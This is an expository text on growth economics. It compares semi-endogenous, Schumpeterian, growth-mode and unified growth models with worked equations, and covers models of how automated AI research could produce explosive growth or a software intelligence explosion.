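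The loop is harder to reconcile with Jones's accounting of recent growth. In the 2023 slides, Jones notes that growth takes off only if the benefit of sharing ideas outweighs the Malthusian pressure on land. In Kremer's formula, the growth rate of population scales as N^(λ − (1−α)β), so it accelerates only if λ/β is greater than land's share of output, 1−α. Kremer arrived at a ratio of 2 by treating modern productivity growth as steady-state growth. In the US accounting, Jones attributes most of that growth to temporary sources and uses a ratio of one-third. If land's share is also one-third, the two forces cancel and population grows at a constant percentage rate. The loop therefore produces acceleration only if land's share was less than one-third or λ/β is higher than Jones assumes.

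### When the number of researchers shrinks

The steady-state formula applies to a growing population. *The End of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) examines a shrinking population, which Jones considers a real possibility. Keeping a population constant takes slightly more than two births per woman. In the UN figures he uses, the rate was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain.

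Suppose the number of researchers falls at rate d, starting when technology stands at A₀ and is growing at g₀. Research effort L^λ then declines at λd, and the idea production function becomes

(dA/dt)/A = g₀ e^(−λdt) (A/A₀)^−β

Moving the terms in A to one side and integrating from today to time t gives

(A/A₀)^β = 1 + (βg₀/(λd)) × (1 − e^(−λdt))

As t increases, the exponential term goes to zero, and technology approaches a ceiling of

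A/A₀ = (1 + βg₀/(λd))^(1/β)

Suppose λ = 1 and β = 3, technology initially grows by 1 percent a year, and the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year. Then βg₀/(λd) is 3, and the ceiling on technology is the cube root of 4, or about 1.59 times today's level. If income is proportional to technology, people will never be more than 59 percent richer than they are today, and half of that gain comes in the first 49 years.

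The ceiling exists because the total amount of future research is finite. With λ = 1, a workforce that shrinks by 1 percent a year forever does only as much work in total as today's workforce would do in 100 years. If the number of researchers stayed constant, technology would reach the 59 percent mark after a century and keep rising, though ever more slowly. In this theory, even a small population can become richer without limit, provided it does not keep shrinking.

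Even if φ is 1, growth falls to zero as researchers disappear, and the ceiling is e^(g₀/d). The table compares the two theories for λ = 1 and initial technology growth of 1 percent.

| Yearly decline in researchers | Final gain, β = 3 | Years to half the gain | Final gain, φ = 1 | Years to half the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 91% | 86 | 639% | 252 |
| 1% | 59% | 49 | 172% | 97 |
| 2% | 36% | 28 | 65% | 41 |

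Jones calls this outcome, in which living standards stagnate while the population dwindles away, the "Empty Planet".

### Whether policy could come too late

Jones then lets families choose how many children to have. Parents care about their descendants but ignore the benefits that a child's ideas may bring to everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. In his main example, population falls by 0.5 percent a year. Under the best policy, it would grow by 1.16 percent a year, and income per person would grow by 0.43 percent a year forever.

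This policy is best only if society adopts it in time. As population falls and technology advances, each person has more existing knowledge to draw on, and one more child's ideas add less to it. In the example, once technology growth has slowed to 0.1 percent a year, extra people contribute too little for renewed population growth to be worthwhile, and even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet.

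In the example, an economy that starts with technology growth of 1 percent takes about 240 years to reach the turning point. The policy is extreme, since people would spend 46 percent of their time producing and raising children, compared with 12.5 percent without it. "Best" here means best for a family that values its own line of descendants. Jones acknowledges that economists have no agreed way to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

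Sam Kortum (2022), in a discussion of *The End of Economic Growth*, was not sure stagnation would matter much. He felt wistful imagining the last million people on Earth, but doubted he would care if they were "only 2.7 times richer than us". That multiple assumes φ = 1 and a population decline of 1 percent a year.

Population may also not fall forever. Jones notes that groups with high birth rates could come to make up more of the population, such as the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, where women have had more than seven children on average in recent decades. He is less persuaded that a shrinking population would grow steadily richer by sharing the machines it inherits. Machines wear out at 3 to 5 percent a year or more, while populations shrink by perhaps 1 percent or less, so capital per person would not keep rising.

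Jones assumes that ideas are never lost. If they can be, technology could shrink rather than stagnate. Le Van and colleagues let a fraction of knowledge become obsolete each year. If research depends only on researchers and existing knowledge, their model gives the same long-run growth rate as Jones's, about λn/β. In their model, the formula also holds when n is negative, provided that knowledge becomes obsolete fast enough. With λ = 1, β = 3 and researchers declining by 1 percent a year, technology would eventually shrink by about a third of a percent a year. Whether that could happen depends on how much knowledge a society loses when fewer people are left to maintain it. Kremer thought such losses "of limited importance when looking at the world as a whole", but he was writing about a world whose population had nearly always grown.

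## The view that population size does not set the pace

A country with twice as many people may also make twice as many kinds of product. If it also has twice as many researchers, each product has the same number of researchers as before and improves no faster. In the late 1990s, several economists used this idea to explain why the growing number of researchers had not made growth accelerate. Unlike Jones, they kept φ at 1, so in their models a constant population can sustain growth forever. Other authors divide history into a few periods with different growth rates, and also give population size a smaller role than Kremer did.

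### More people, more products

Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, argues that a bigger market makes innovation more profitable, but that the extra research may produce different solutions to the same problem. He took this idea from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator. In Young's example, having more types of contraceptive to choose from makes the average user better off. But each type needs its own research to keep improving, so total research can rise without speeding up the improvement of any of them.

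Peretto, Dinopoulos and Thompson, and Howitt developed related models. Economists often call this family Schumpeterian, after Joseph Schumpeter, who described growth as new products displacing old ones.

Let Q be the number of product lines and A the average technology in each. Research per line, L/Q, takes the place of L in the idea production function. With φ = 1,

(dA/dt)/A = δ (L/Q)^λ

If a share s of the population N does research, then L = sN. If the number of product lines is proportional to population, we can choose units so that Q = N, and

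(dA/dt)/A = δ (sN/N)^λ = δ s^λ

On this view, the growth rate of technology depends on the share of people in research rather than the size of the population, so a subsidy that permanently raises that share also permanently raises growth.

Population still affects income, because people value variety. If 1 percent more variety raises income per person by v percent, and population grows at rate n, income per person grows at vn + δs^λ. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, therefore objected to the phrase "growth without scale effects", which three papers in this literature used in their titles. Their models remove the strong scale effect but keep a weak one. The table compares the long-run growth rate of technology in three kinds of model, for λ = 1.

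| Change | φ = 1, fixed number of products | φ below 1 | φ = 1, products proportional to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population doubles, research share stays the same | doubles | rises only temporarily | unchanged |
| Research share doubles, population stays the same | doubles | rises only temporarily | doubles |
| Population and research share stay constant | constant | falls towards zero | constant |

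### Whether products keep pace with people

Jones's main objection was that the number of products has to grow exactly in step with population. Suppose instead that Q = N^κ. Technology then grows at the rate

δ s^λ N^(λ(1−κ))

If κ is below 1, research per product rises with population, and growth accelerates as it does in Romer's model. If κ is above 1, research per product keeps falling as population grows, and the growth rate of technology falls towards zero. Income per person then keeps growing only because population growth adds variety. The models therefore need both κ = 1 and φ = 1, which Jones later called a "double knife-edge".

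A small departure from κ = 1 takes a long time to have much effect. At κ = 0.9 and λ = 1, a fourfold increase in population raises a growth rate of 2 percent to about 2.3 percent. At κ = 1.1, the same increase lowers the rate to about 1.7 percent. Jones accepted that the models could describe growth well if both parameters were close to 1, and in 1998 he thought only empirical work could determine their values.

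Defenders of the models reply that population affects the number of products through the entry of new firms. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, argue that a larger population has more people who might enter an industry with a new product. Inventors also have a motive to create a new product rather than improve somebody else's, because they need a monopoly to recover their costs. This explains why the number of products should rise with population, but not why it should rise in exact proportion. For example, κ is above 1 if existing products make it easier to invent new ones.

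Ha and Howitt also answer the objection by arguing that fixing φ and κ at 1 makes the theory easier to refute, because it leaves fewer parameters to adjust. In their view, the theory should therefore get credit if it fits the data as well as one whose parameters can be chosen freely.

### The cost of too many products

The economist Philip Trammell found a different difficulty. If growth depends on the number of researchers per product, a society could grow faster by making fewer products. Suppose that λ = 1, technology grows by 2 percent a year, and halving the number of products costs people 16 percent of their income. Each remaining product then has twice as many researchers, so technology grows by 4 percent a year. The faster growth makes up for the lost variety in about nine years, and after that people are richer than they would have been, by a growing margin.

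*The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates that, under standard assumptions, permanently cutting product variety to early modern levels would be as valuable as a roughly hundredfold rise in the level of income. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell finds such a large gain implausible, since any country or large firm could have tried making the cut. Peretto's newer models do not require an exact match between products and people, but Trammell thinks they make the problem of excess variety worse.

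Young's original model avoids the problem because extra researchers on the same product achieve very little, so a larger population can do useful research only by working on more products. The 2026 paper calls such severely diminishing returns "empirically questionable". They also remove most of the scale effect on their own, so the spread of products explains little of its removal.

Trammell draws two different forecasts for automated research from these models. If returns to research within each product diminish severely, even an enormous number of automated researchers could improve each product only at some maximum rate. Output would still accelerate if robots built more robots with ever better methods, but perhaps slowly. If returns diminish less severely, people have been wasting research on needless variety. Automated researchers could then speed up growth greatly by concentrating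 on fewer products, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. Trammell considers the second case much less plausible.

### Early tests favoured the product models

Steady growth requires a constant share of resources in research in the product models, and steady growth in the number of researchers in Jones's model. Ha and Howitt compared the two predictions with US data from 1950 to 2000. Productivity grew by an average of 1.4 percent a year, with no overall trend. From 1957 on, research spending stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent of GDP. But the growth rate of the number of researchers fell by more than two-thirds after 1953, both in the United States and in five leading economies combined. In a semi-endogenous model, productivity growth should eventually have fallen too. It fell until about 1975 but then rose.

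Ha and Howitt also tested for cointegration. Two series are cointegrated if both drift over time but some fixed combination of them keeps returning to a stable level. Semi-endogenous theory implies that the logarithms of productivity and research effort are cointegrated, but Ha and Howitt did not find this. The product models imply a stable ratio of research to the size of the economy, and all seven measures they used for this ratio passed a standard test of stability.

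In a third test, they fitted both theories to data up to 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and forecast productivity from there to 2000. The product model did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. The semi-endogenous model's average error was almost twice as large, and it kept predicting a slowdown while growth was picking up. Within the full sample, though, neither theory fitted productivity much better than a straight line.

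The results depend partly on military research. If defence and space projects are excluded, the research share of GDP rises steadily, which contradicts the product models. The growth rate of the number of researchers also no longer falls significantly. Ha and Howitt included these projects because much of the modern computer and aircraft industries came out of defence research. The semi-endogenous forecasts were still poor when the projects were left out.

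Madsen (2008) reached a similar conclusion with data from several countries. *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models* (Herzer, 2020) reports that Madsen found strong evidence that research effort moves with the size of the economy and only weak evidence that it moves with productivity. In most of his regressions, productivity grew faster where research was a larger share of the economy, while growth in research effort had no significant effect on productivity growth or appeared to reduce it.

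### Later tests point the other way

Herzer reviewed 17 studies and found much support for the product models, but also problems with every study. One problem concerns the test of whether the research share is stable. The share of US workers in research had tripled by 1993, so it was plainly not stable. Yet the usual test classified it as stable when Herzer included one year of lagged changes, as standard criteria recommend, though not when the test included four years.

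Many researcher counts also had gaps, which economists filled by interpolating between the years they had. Ha and Howitt had no counts before 1965 for four of their five countries and relied on Jones's estimates. Errors in such estimates can hide a real link between research and productivity.

Other studies measured new ideas by patents, and several estimated that φ is close to 1, but patents appear to be a poor measure. The stock of US patent applications grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1980 to 2014. If that stock had represented technology, output per worker should have grown by about 4 percent a year, but it grew by 1.6 percent.

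Herzer ran new tests on the United States and 19 other rich countries for 1980 to 2014, using data on productivity, employment and the number of researchers, with no gaps filled in. He found strong evidence for semi-endogenous growth. The share of workers in research had risen steeply without a lasting increase in productivity growth.

Kruse-Andersen (2023), in *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models*, built a general model that contains the rival theories as special cases and tested it on US data for 1953 to 2018. The results went against the fully endogenous version and supported several others, including the semi-endogenous one. They also suggested that innovations become harder to achieve as technology advances. Kruse-Andersen forecast that the slowdown in US productivity growth would continue for decades. The paper's 2017 draft put long-run growth in GDP per worker at between zero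 and 1.1 percent a year.

The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement. The research share of the US economy was nearly flat in the second half of the twentieth century when measured by spending, but rose a great deal when measured by number of researchers. With the second measure, a product model with λ = 1 would predict a large acceleration that did not happen. The period also matters, because Ha and Howitt's data end in 2000, after 25 years of rising productivity growth, while Kruse-Andersen's include the slowdown that followed.

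A positive link between the research share and growth cannot settle the question either, because, as Herzer explains, a rising share also speeds up growth for a time in semi-endogenous models. *R&D policy and Schumpeterian growth* found that in US manufacturing, tax credits for research had a long-lasting effect on growth, while direct subsidies had only a short-run effect. The paper presents this as support for fully endogenous theory, but in semi-endogenous models with a low β, a temporary boost can also last for generations.

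The later tests make φ = 1 less likely, though half a century is a short period for testing a theory about the long run. Measuring research productivity in individual products may not settle the question. Trammell, citing work by Aghion and co-authors, notes that when a product becomes hard to improve, firms may abandon it and start on a new one. Research productivity could then fall in every existing product without falling in the economy as a whole.

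### History as a few growth modes

A different challenge to Kremer concerns the shape of the historical curve. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, proposed that the world economy has grown at a few constant rates, one after another. He fitted world product, the total output of the world economy, with a sum of exponentials:

W(t) = c₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

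Each term has its own doubling time D and starting size c. A fast-growing term has little effect on total output while it is small. Once it becomes the largest, the whole economy grows at that term's rate.

Hanson used 54 estimates of economic output covering two million years. Most came from the economist Brad De Long, who had inferred early output from population. A sum of four exponentials fitted the estimates with an average error of 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola. Some of this advantage comes from the sum's flexibility, since it has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three.

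One of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, seemed only to smooth the change from farming to industry, so Hanson preferred a version that joins successive modes x and y by the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). At a = 1 this is an ordinary sum. A higher a makes the change sharper, and an a near zero makes it very gradual.

| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Became largest | Doubling time, preferred version | Became largest |
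|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The fitted value of a was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming displaced hunting quickly, while farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories supplied farmers with better tools.

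Both versions predicted faster growth than has since occurred. In the preferred version, the world economy was still halfway through the change to industry in 2020, so it should have been doubling more slowly than every 6.3 years. The fitted values still imply that world product would double within about 13 years of 2000, but it took about 19.

Hanson then asked when another mode might begin. In the preferred version, each new mode grew roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before, if the evolution of larger animal brains counts as the mode before hunting. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. If the industrial mode lasts as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the change would come in 2067 or 2075. Another way of counting doublings gave dates of 1976 and 1996, which had already passed when Hanson revised the paper.

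These forecasts rest on three past jumps, one of which was not economic. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, concludes more cautiously from the same history that 120 years of steady growth do not rule out another increase, because growth has increased greatly in the past for reasons that nobody fully understands.

Adding researchers would not change the growth rate within one of Hanson's modes, but it might start the next mode sooner. He suggests that a mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or that a larger economy has more chances of discovering one. He notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, and speculates that networks of specialists sharing knowledge may drive the industrial mode.

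### What ends a period of stagnation

Hanson's curves describe changes of pace without explaining them. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* (Dow and Reed 2008) attributes the changes before farming to climate. In its model, children copy their parents' methods of getting food, sometimes make mistakes, and keep the mistakes that work better. Methods for each food improve toward a limit, and nobody improves methods for foods that nobody eats. A society in a stable climate therefore becomes very good at getting a few foods and then stagnates.

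A warmer, wetter climate lets population grow, and the larger population may find it worthwhile to try new foods. People then get better at collecting and preparing them, and keep that knowledge when the climate worsens. Population size matters here only because it links a climate shock to a burst of learning. Adding people to a society that uses the same few foods would bring it to the limit sooner and leave it there. Dow and Reed conclude from regional archaeological evidence that growth rates before agriculture were typically centred on zero.

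Hansen and Prescott, in *Malthus to Solow* (1998), explain the shift to industry without giving population any influence on technology. In their model, the same goods can be made with an older technology that uses land, labour and capital, or a newer one that uses only labour and capital. Both technologies improve at constant rates set outside the model.

At first the newer technology is so unproductive that a firm using it could not cover the going wages and the cost of capital. Everybody uses the older one, and the Malthusian link keeps income per person from rising. But the newer technology's potential productivity keeps rising. Once it is high enough, firms start to adopt the newer technology, and workers and capital move out of land-based production. Output no longer depends much on a fixed amount of land, so population growth stops cancelling out the gains, and income per person rises.

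As long as the newer technology keeps improving, the switch must eventually happen, whatever the population size. The model contains no research, so adding researchers would have no effect. It shows how steady technological progress could produce stagnation and then growth, but it does not explain why the industrial technology was improving before anyone used it.

Galor and Weil, in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000), keep Kremer's link from people to ideas and add parents' decisions about education. In their unified growth theory, a single model covers stagnation, the take-off and modern growth. The growth rate of technology depends on both education e and population N:

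(dA/dt)/A = G(e, N)

Technology grows faster with a larger population and with more education. Parents divide their time and income between having more children and educating the ones they have. When technology changes slowly, children can manage with what their parents know, so schooling is not worthwhile. With few people, technology and population both grow slowly, as in Kremer's model.

Over many generations, the growing population speeds up technological change until it passes a threshold. New methods then make old skills obsolete, and educated people adapt more easily, so parents begin to invest in schooling. Educated people advance technology faster, which makes education more valuable. For a while, higher incomes let families have more children and educate them better. Eventually parents have fewer children and give each more schooling, which produces the demographic transition. If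 population then stops growing, technology can still advance at a constant rate, because that rate depends on the level of education rather than its growth.

In this theory, population therefore starts the process, but education turns slow progress into modern growth. Adding people without schooling would speed up technological progress only a little, unless it pushed a society over the threshold. Adding educated people would do more, and educating the existing population could also speed up progress.

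## The view that AI researchers would act like added population

The demographic transition ended the feedback loop in which more people produced more ideas and more ideas supported more people. Richer societies no longer have more children, but they can build more computers. If software on those computers could do research, higher output would once again produce more researchers.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, makes this argument. Davidson calls an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. For most of history, people, tools and technology were all accumulable, and together they had increasing returns, so growth sped up. Davidson estimates that people stopped being accumulable in about 1880. Tools and technology continued to accumulate, but they did not have increasing returns on their own, so growth became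 steady. AI that could replace workers and researchers would make labour accumulable again.

By default, Davidson expects that growth would then accelerate as it did before. He defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year, which would double output in under three years. The growth rate has risen tenfold before, from 0.3 to 3 percent a year within a few hundred years.

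Economists have generally not expected explosive growth. In a survey that Davidson cites, all the experts thought it 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year, on average, until 2100. Davidson replies that few of them specialised in such long forecasts and that the survey did not mention advanced AI. He takes other objections more seriously, including that no sector of the economy yet shows explosive growth and that some tasks may resist automation. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain", and that stagnation is also plausible. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, report that Davidson tentatively put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

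Davidson's default expectation assumes that the loop between people and ideas caused growth to accelerate in the past. If better institutions caused the acceleration, restoring the loop might speed up growth less. Erdil and Besiroglu find the argument persuasive even if the theory describes the distant past poorly, because the equations require only that machines will be able to do the work and that output will be able to pay for more machines.

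### Copies instead of children

In the models, an additional AI researcher counts as an additional person in L. But L can grow much faster when it consists of machines.

| | Newborn person | New copy of an AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Time before doing research | Two decades or more | As long as it takes to start the program |
| Skills at the start | None | Everything the original has learned |
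| Working speed | Limited by the human brain | Rises with better computers and software |
| Main cost | Upbringing and education | Computing power and electricity |
| Effect of higher output | No longer raises births | Pays for more copies |

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) pointed out that only the first very intelligent machine would be expensive to train, because its memory could be copied to the next. Copying would remove the obstacle that Jones saw in education, where each generation starts from nothing.

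Training an AI system also takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a system owns enough computers to run many copies. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that the developers of the leading systems of the time could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that if AI reached expert level in research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, the computers a single leading developer has now could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

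The AI workforce would also grow as software became more efficient. Chan and colleagues calculate that even the current pace of improvement would multiply the workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

AI researchers could work around the clock, and an earlier saved version could replace a copy that went wrong. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to duplicate less work than people do, which would raise λ, because copies can share databases in a way that people cannot share memories. Solomonoff suggested that doubling the size of a machine would more than double its scientific output, which means a λ above 1. Human scientists exchange ideas through speech, "via channels of very small capacity", while every part of a large machine could have rapid access to every other part.

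The cost of a machine researcher is much less certain. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that each AI worker would need about $15,000 of hardware, based on hardware prices and an estimate of the computation done by the human brain. In their model, an economy with such workers would grow by more than 30 percent a year if it invested a fifth of its output, even without technological progress. The $15,000 estimate holds only if AI software uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does. Eth and Davidson warn that the first capable systems might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thinking, in which case ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people.

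### The software loop

The simplest model leaves out the rest of the economy. Let C be the amount of computing power and A the efficiency of AI software. Their product is effective compute, which the model counts in researcher-equivalents. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. When machines do all the research,

L = C × A

Putting this into the idea production function gives

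dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^φ = δ C^λ A^(λ+φ)

Since φ = 1 − β, this is the same as

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Dividing by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

(dA/dt)/A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Better software supports more researchers, which raises the growth rate through λ, but it also makes further progress harder, which lowers the rate through β. If λ is greater than β, growth accelerates and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is less than β, software keeps improving but at a falling percentage rate.

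Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ = 1 and β = 0.8, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13 percent less time. If β is instead 1.25, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^0.25, or about 1.19, so the next doubling takes about 19 percent longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling | Months, β = 0.8 | Months, β = 1 | Months, β = 1.25 |
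|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12 | 12.0 |
| Second | 10.4 | 12 | 14.3 |
| Third | 9.1 | 12 | 17.0 |
| Fifth | 6.9 | 12 | 24.0 |
| Tenth | 3.4 | 12 | 57.1 |
| First ten together | 70 | 120 | 295 |

At β = 0.8, infinitely many doublings would take 7.7 years in total. With the same β but a constant number of human researchers, each doubling would take 74 percent longer than the one before. The loop also makes a large difference at β = 1.25, where growth slows even with the loop, because with a constant number of human researchers each doubling would take 138 percent longer than the one before.

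A one-off doubling of computing power, C, immediately multiplies the growth rate of software efficiency by 2^λ. If C keeps growing at rate n and β is greater than λ, software growth settles at λn/(β−λ). With λ = 1, β = 1.25 and computing power growing by 10 percent a year, software efficiency would eventually grow by 40 percent a year, compared with the 8 percent that a human workforce growing at the same rate would sustain.

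Fixed computing power plays the same role in this model as fixed land does in Kremer's. But the loop is weaker, because AI researchers working on software do not produce more computing power, whereas additional farmers help grow their own food. In Kremer's model with α at two-thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people, so growth accelerates if 3λ is greater than β. A 1 percent improvement in software supports only 1 percent more AI researchers, so growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If β is between λ and 3λ, the Malthusian loop would therefore accelerate growth, but the software loop would slow down.

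The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but the philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that the time between generations of AI matters too.

### Early equations for a singularity

Solomonoff worked out a similar loop in 1985. He was an early AI researcher, and his model covered a community of computer scientists that was partly human and partly artificial. Let c be its size, with the human community counted as 1, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. If R is yearly spending on artificial scientists, then

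dc/dt = Rx

(dx/dt)/x = ac

He chose the constant a so that the human community alone would double x every four years, roughly the trend of the time. In the second equation, the growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the number of researchers, so β is 0 and progress does not get harder as computing advances.

Under these assumptions, c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive amount of spending. If each year's spending could buy, at the starting prices, machines equal to a tenth of the human community, c would become infinite in about 11 years. It would take less than 5 years with ten times as much spending, and just over 21 with a tenth as much. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would eventually fail, because computing costs could not keep falling exponentially forever. He still thought a hundredfold expansion of the scientific community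 was very likely within those 11 years.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec tested how much such a result depends on optimistic assumptions. When a constant number of people adds to knowledge at a steady pace, and each addition multiplies the speed of computers, that speed grows exponentially. If computers do the research instead, and knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, both knowledge and computer speed reach infinity at a finite date.

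Moravec then made the assumptions less favourable because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. If total computing power is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. But if the power of each computer and the number of computers are both proportional to knowledge, total computing power rises with the square of knowledge, and the model again produces a singularity.

In Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, he solved a more general equation, in which a quantity grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself. Any power above 1 gives a singularity. The software loop has this form, with a power of 1 + λ − β. If g₀ is its initial growth rate, it reaches infinity after

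1 / (g₀(λ−β)) years

If growth starts at 50 percent a year, the model reaches infinite growth in 10 years when λ exceeds β by 0.2, but in 100 years when λ exceeds β by only 0.02. When λ is close to β, an accelerating loop and a slowing one would look similar for a long time.

### Paying for researchers out of output

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones brought these ideas into modern growth theory. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, the three economists treated AI as the latest form of automation and showed that automating research could raise growth or, under some conditions, produce a singularity. They also showed that growth could remain limited if essential tasks are hard to improve.

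Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which AI can replace people in both research and production. Let K be the stock of machines, including computers that do human work, and let

Output = A × K^ρ

where ρ is the percentage by which output rises when there are 1 percent more machines. Suppose fixed shares of output pay for research and for new machines. If output is 1 percent higher, research spending is 1 percent higher too, and technology eventually rises by λ/β percent. The stock of machines rises by 1 percent, which adds another ρ percent to output. Growth accelerates if the total response is more than 1 percent:

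λ/β + ρ > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu use a λ/β of 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, so growth accelerates if ρ exceeds 0.68. If every input could be duplicated, doubling them all would double output, and ρ would be 1. Growth would then accelerate at any positive value of λ/β, however fast ideas became harder to find. Land cannot be duplicated, so ρ is below 1 by land's share of output. Growth therefore accelerates only if λ/β exceeds land's share, as in Kremer's model.

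Financing research out of output is therefore a more powerful loop than improving software on a fixed set of computers. With λ = 1, the software loop slows down whenever β is above 1, while the output loop can accelerate even when β is 3 or more. But the output loop requires machines that can replace people in most of the economy, and factories and power stations take longer to build than software takes to copy.

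Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, are more sceptical, partly because they exclude AI with general human-level intelligence. In their first model, AI makes human researchers more productive, and growth can explode only if the human population grows. In their second, AI increases the effective number of researchers, and long-run growth can explode, collapse or stay constant, depending on how hard new ideas are to find. Their simulations with US data produced explosive growth only for specific and perhaps unlikely combinations of parameters.

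The disagreement is largely about whether research will still need people. The number of human researchers still limits L if every AI system needs one to direct it, but if AI systems can replace researchers completely, L is limited by the supply of computing power instead.

### Whether software alone could be enough

Eth and Davidson apply the software loop to actual AI research. They measure returns to research by r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research on it doubles. In the idea production function, r corresponds to λ/β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. The β values of 0.8 and 1.25 in the worked cases correspond to r values of 1.25 and 0.8, respectively.

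AI researchers could become more capable as well as more numerous, and Eth and Davidson measure gains in ability as equivalent increases in number. They count an improvement as a doubling of software if it adds as much to research as running twice as many copies would. The model therefore needs only one measure of AI labour, but it assumes that enough weaker researchers can replace a better one.

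Eth and Davidson estimate from past progress in several kinds of algorithm that r is roughly 1 to 4. Growing computing power allowed more and larger experiments during that period, so they lower the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed set of computers. With λ = 1, that range corresponds to a β between 2 and 0.5. The range includes the threshold for an explosion, so the estimate makes an explosion plausible but doesn't establish that one would happen.

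Full automation would also cause an immediate jump in the growth rate, whatever the value of r. Eth and Davidson estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in early 2025, and guessed that a much larger AI workforce might shorten this to a month or two. For illustration, suppose that the first doubling after automation takes one month:

- At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. Software still improves about 30-fold in the first 300 days.
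- At r = 3, each doubling takes 37 percent less time than the last. The formula reaches infinity after about 80 days.

Eth and Davidson think the first case, a 30-fold improvement in a year, is roughly comparable to the pace of AI progress in early 2025, when hardware growth also contributed. But the improvement would start from systems that could already do all AI research.

No software can improve forever on the same computers, so r must eventually fall to zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason for the limit to be just above human ability. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, and developers were already using close to 10²⁶ to train the most powerful AI systems. If those systems could learn as efficiently as people, training would need only about a hundredth of the computation. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion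 be?* builds on their work by modelling the size of the initial jump and how far software is from its limits.

Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, cite newer estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

### Linking software, hardware and the wider economy

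*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the software loop with the loop through output. Its model has separate research sectors for software, hardware and general technology, which covers the rest of the economy. Progress in one sector can make research in the others more productive.

Two kinds of feedback, technological and economic, connect the sectors. Better software and better chips both make machine labour cheaper, so an advance in chip design also speeds up software research. Better technology also raises output, and the economy invests part of the extra output in more machines and research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

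A simplified version shows how the condition works. Let f be the share of tasks in a sector that machines do, and let research effort be

machine labour^f × human labour^(1−f)

With 1 percent more machine labour, research effort rises by f percent. If λ = 1, that sector's technology eventually rises by f/β percent. Machine labour is itself the product of software efficiency, hardware efficiency and the amount of hardware that the economy has bought, so the percentage increases add up. Growth is explosive if

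f(software)/β(software) + f(hardware)/β(hardware) + e > 1

where e is the percentage by which 1 percent more machine labour eventually raises output, and with it the amount of hardware.

Davidson and colleagues use a β of 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general technology. The table shows how much automation is needed if machines do the same share f of tasks in every sector listed.

| Where machines do a share f of the tasks | Sum of the terms | Threshold for f |
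|---|---|---|
| Software research only | f | 100% |
| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | 17% |
| Everywhere, including the production of goods | about 7.5f | 13% |

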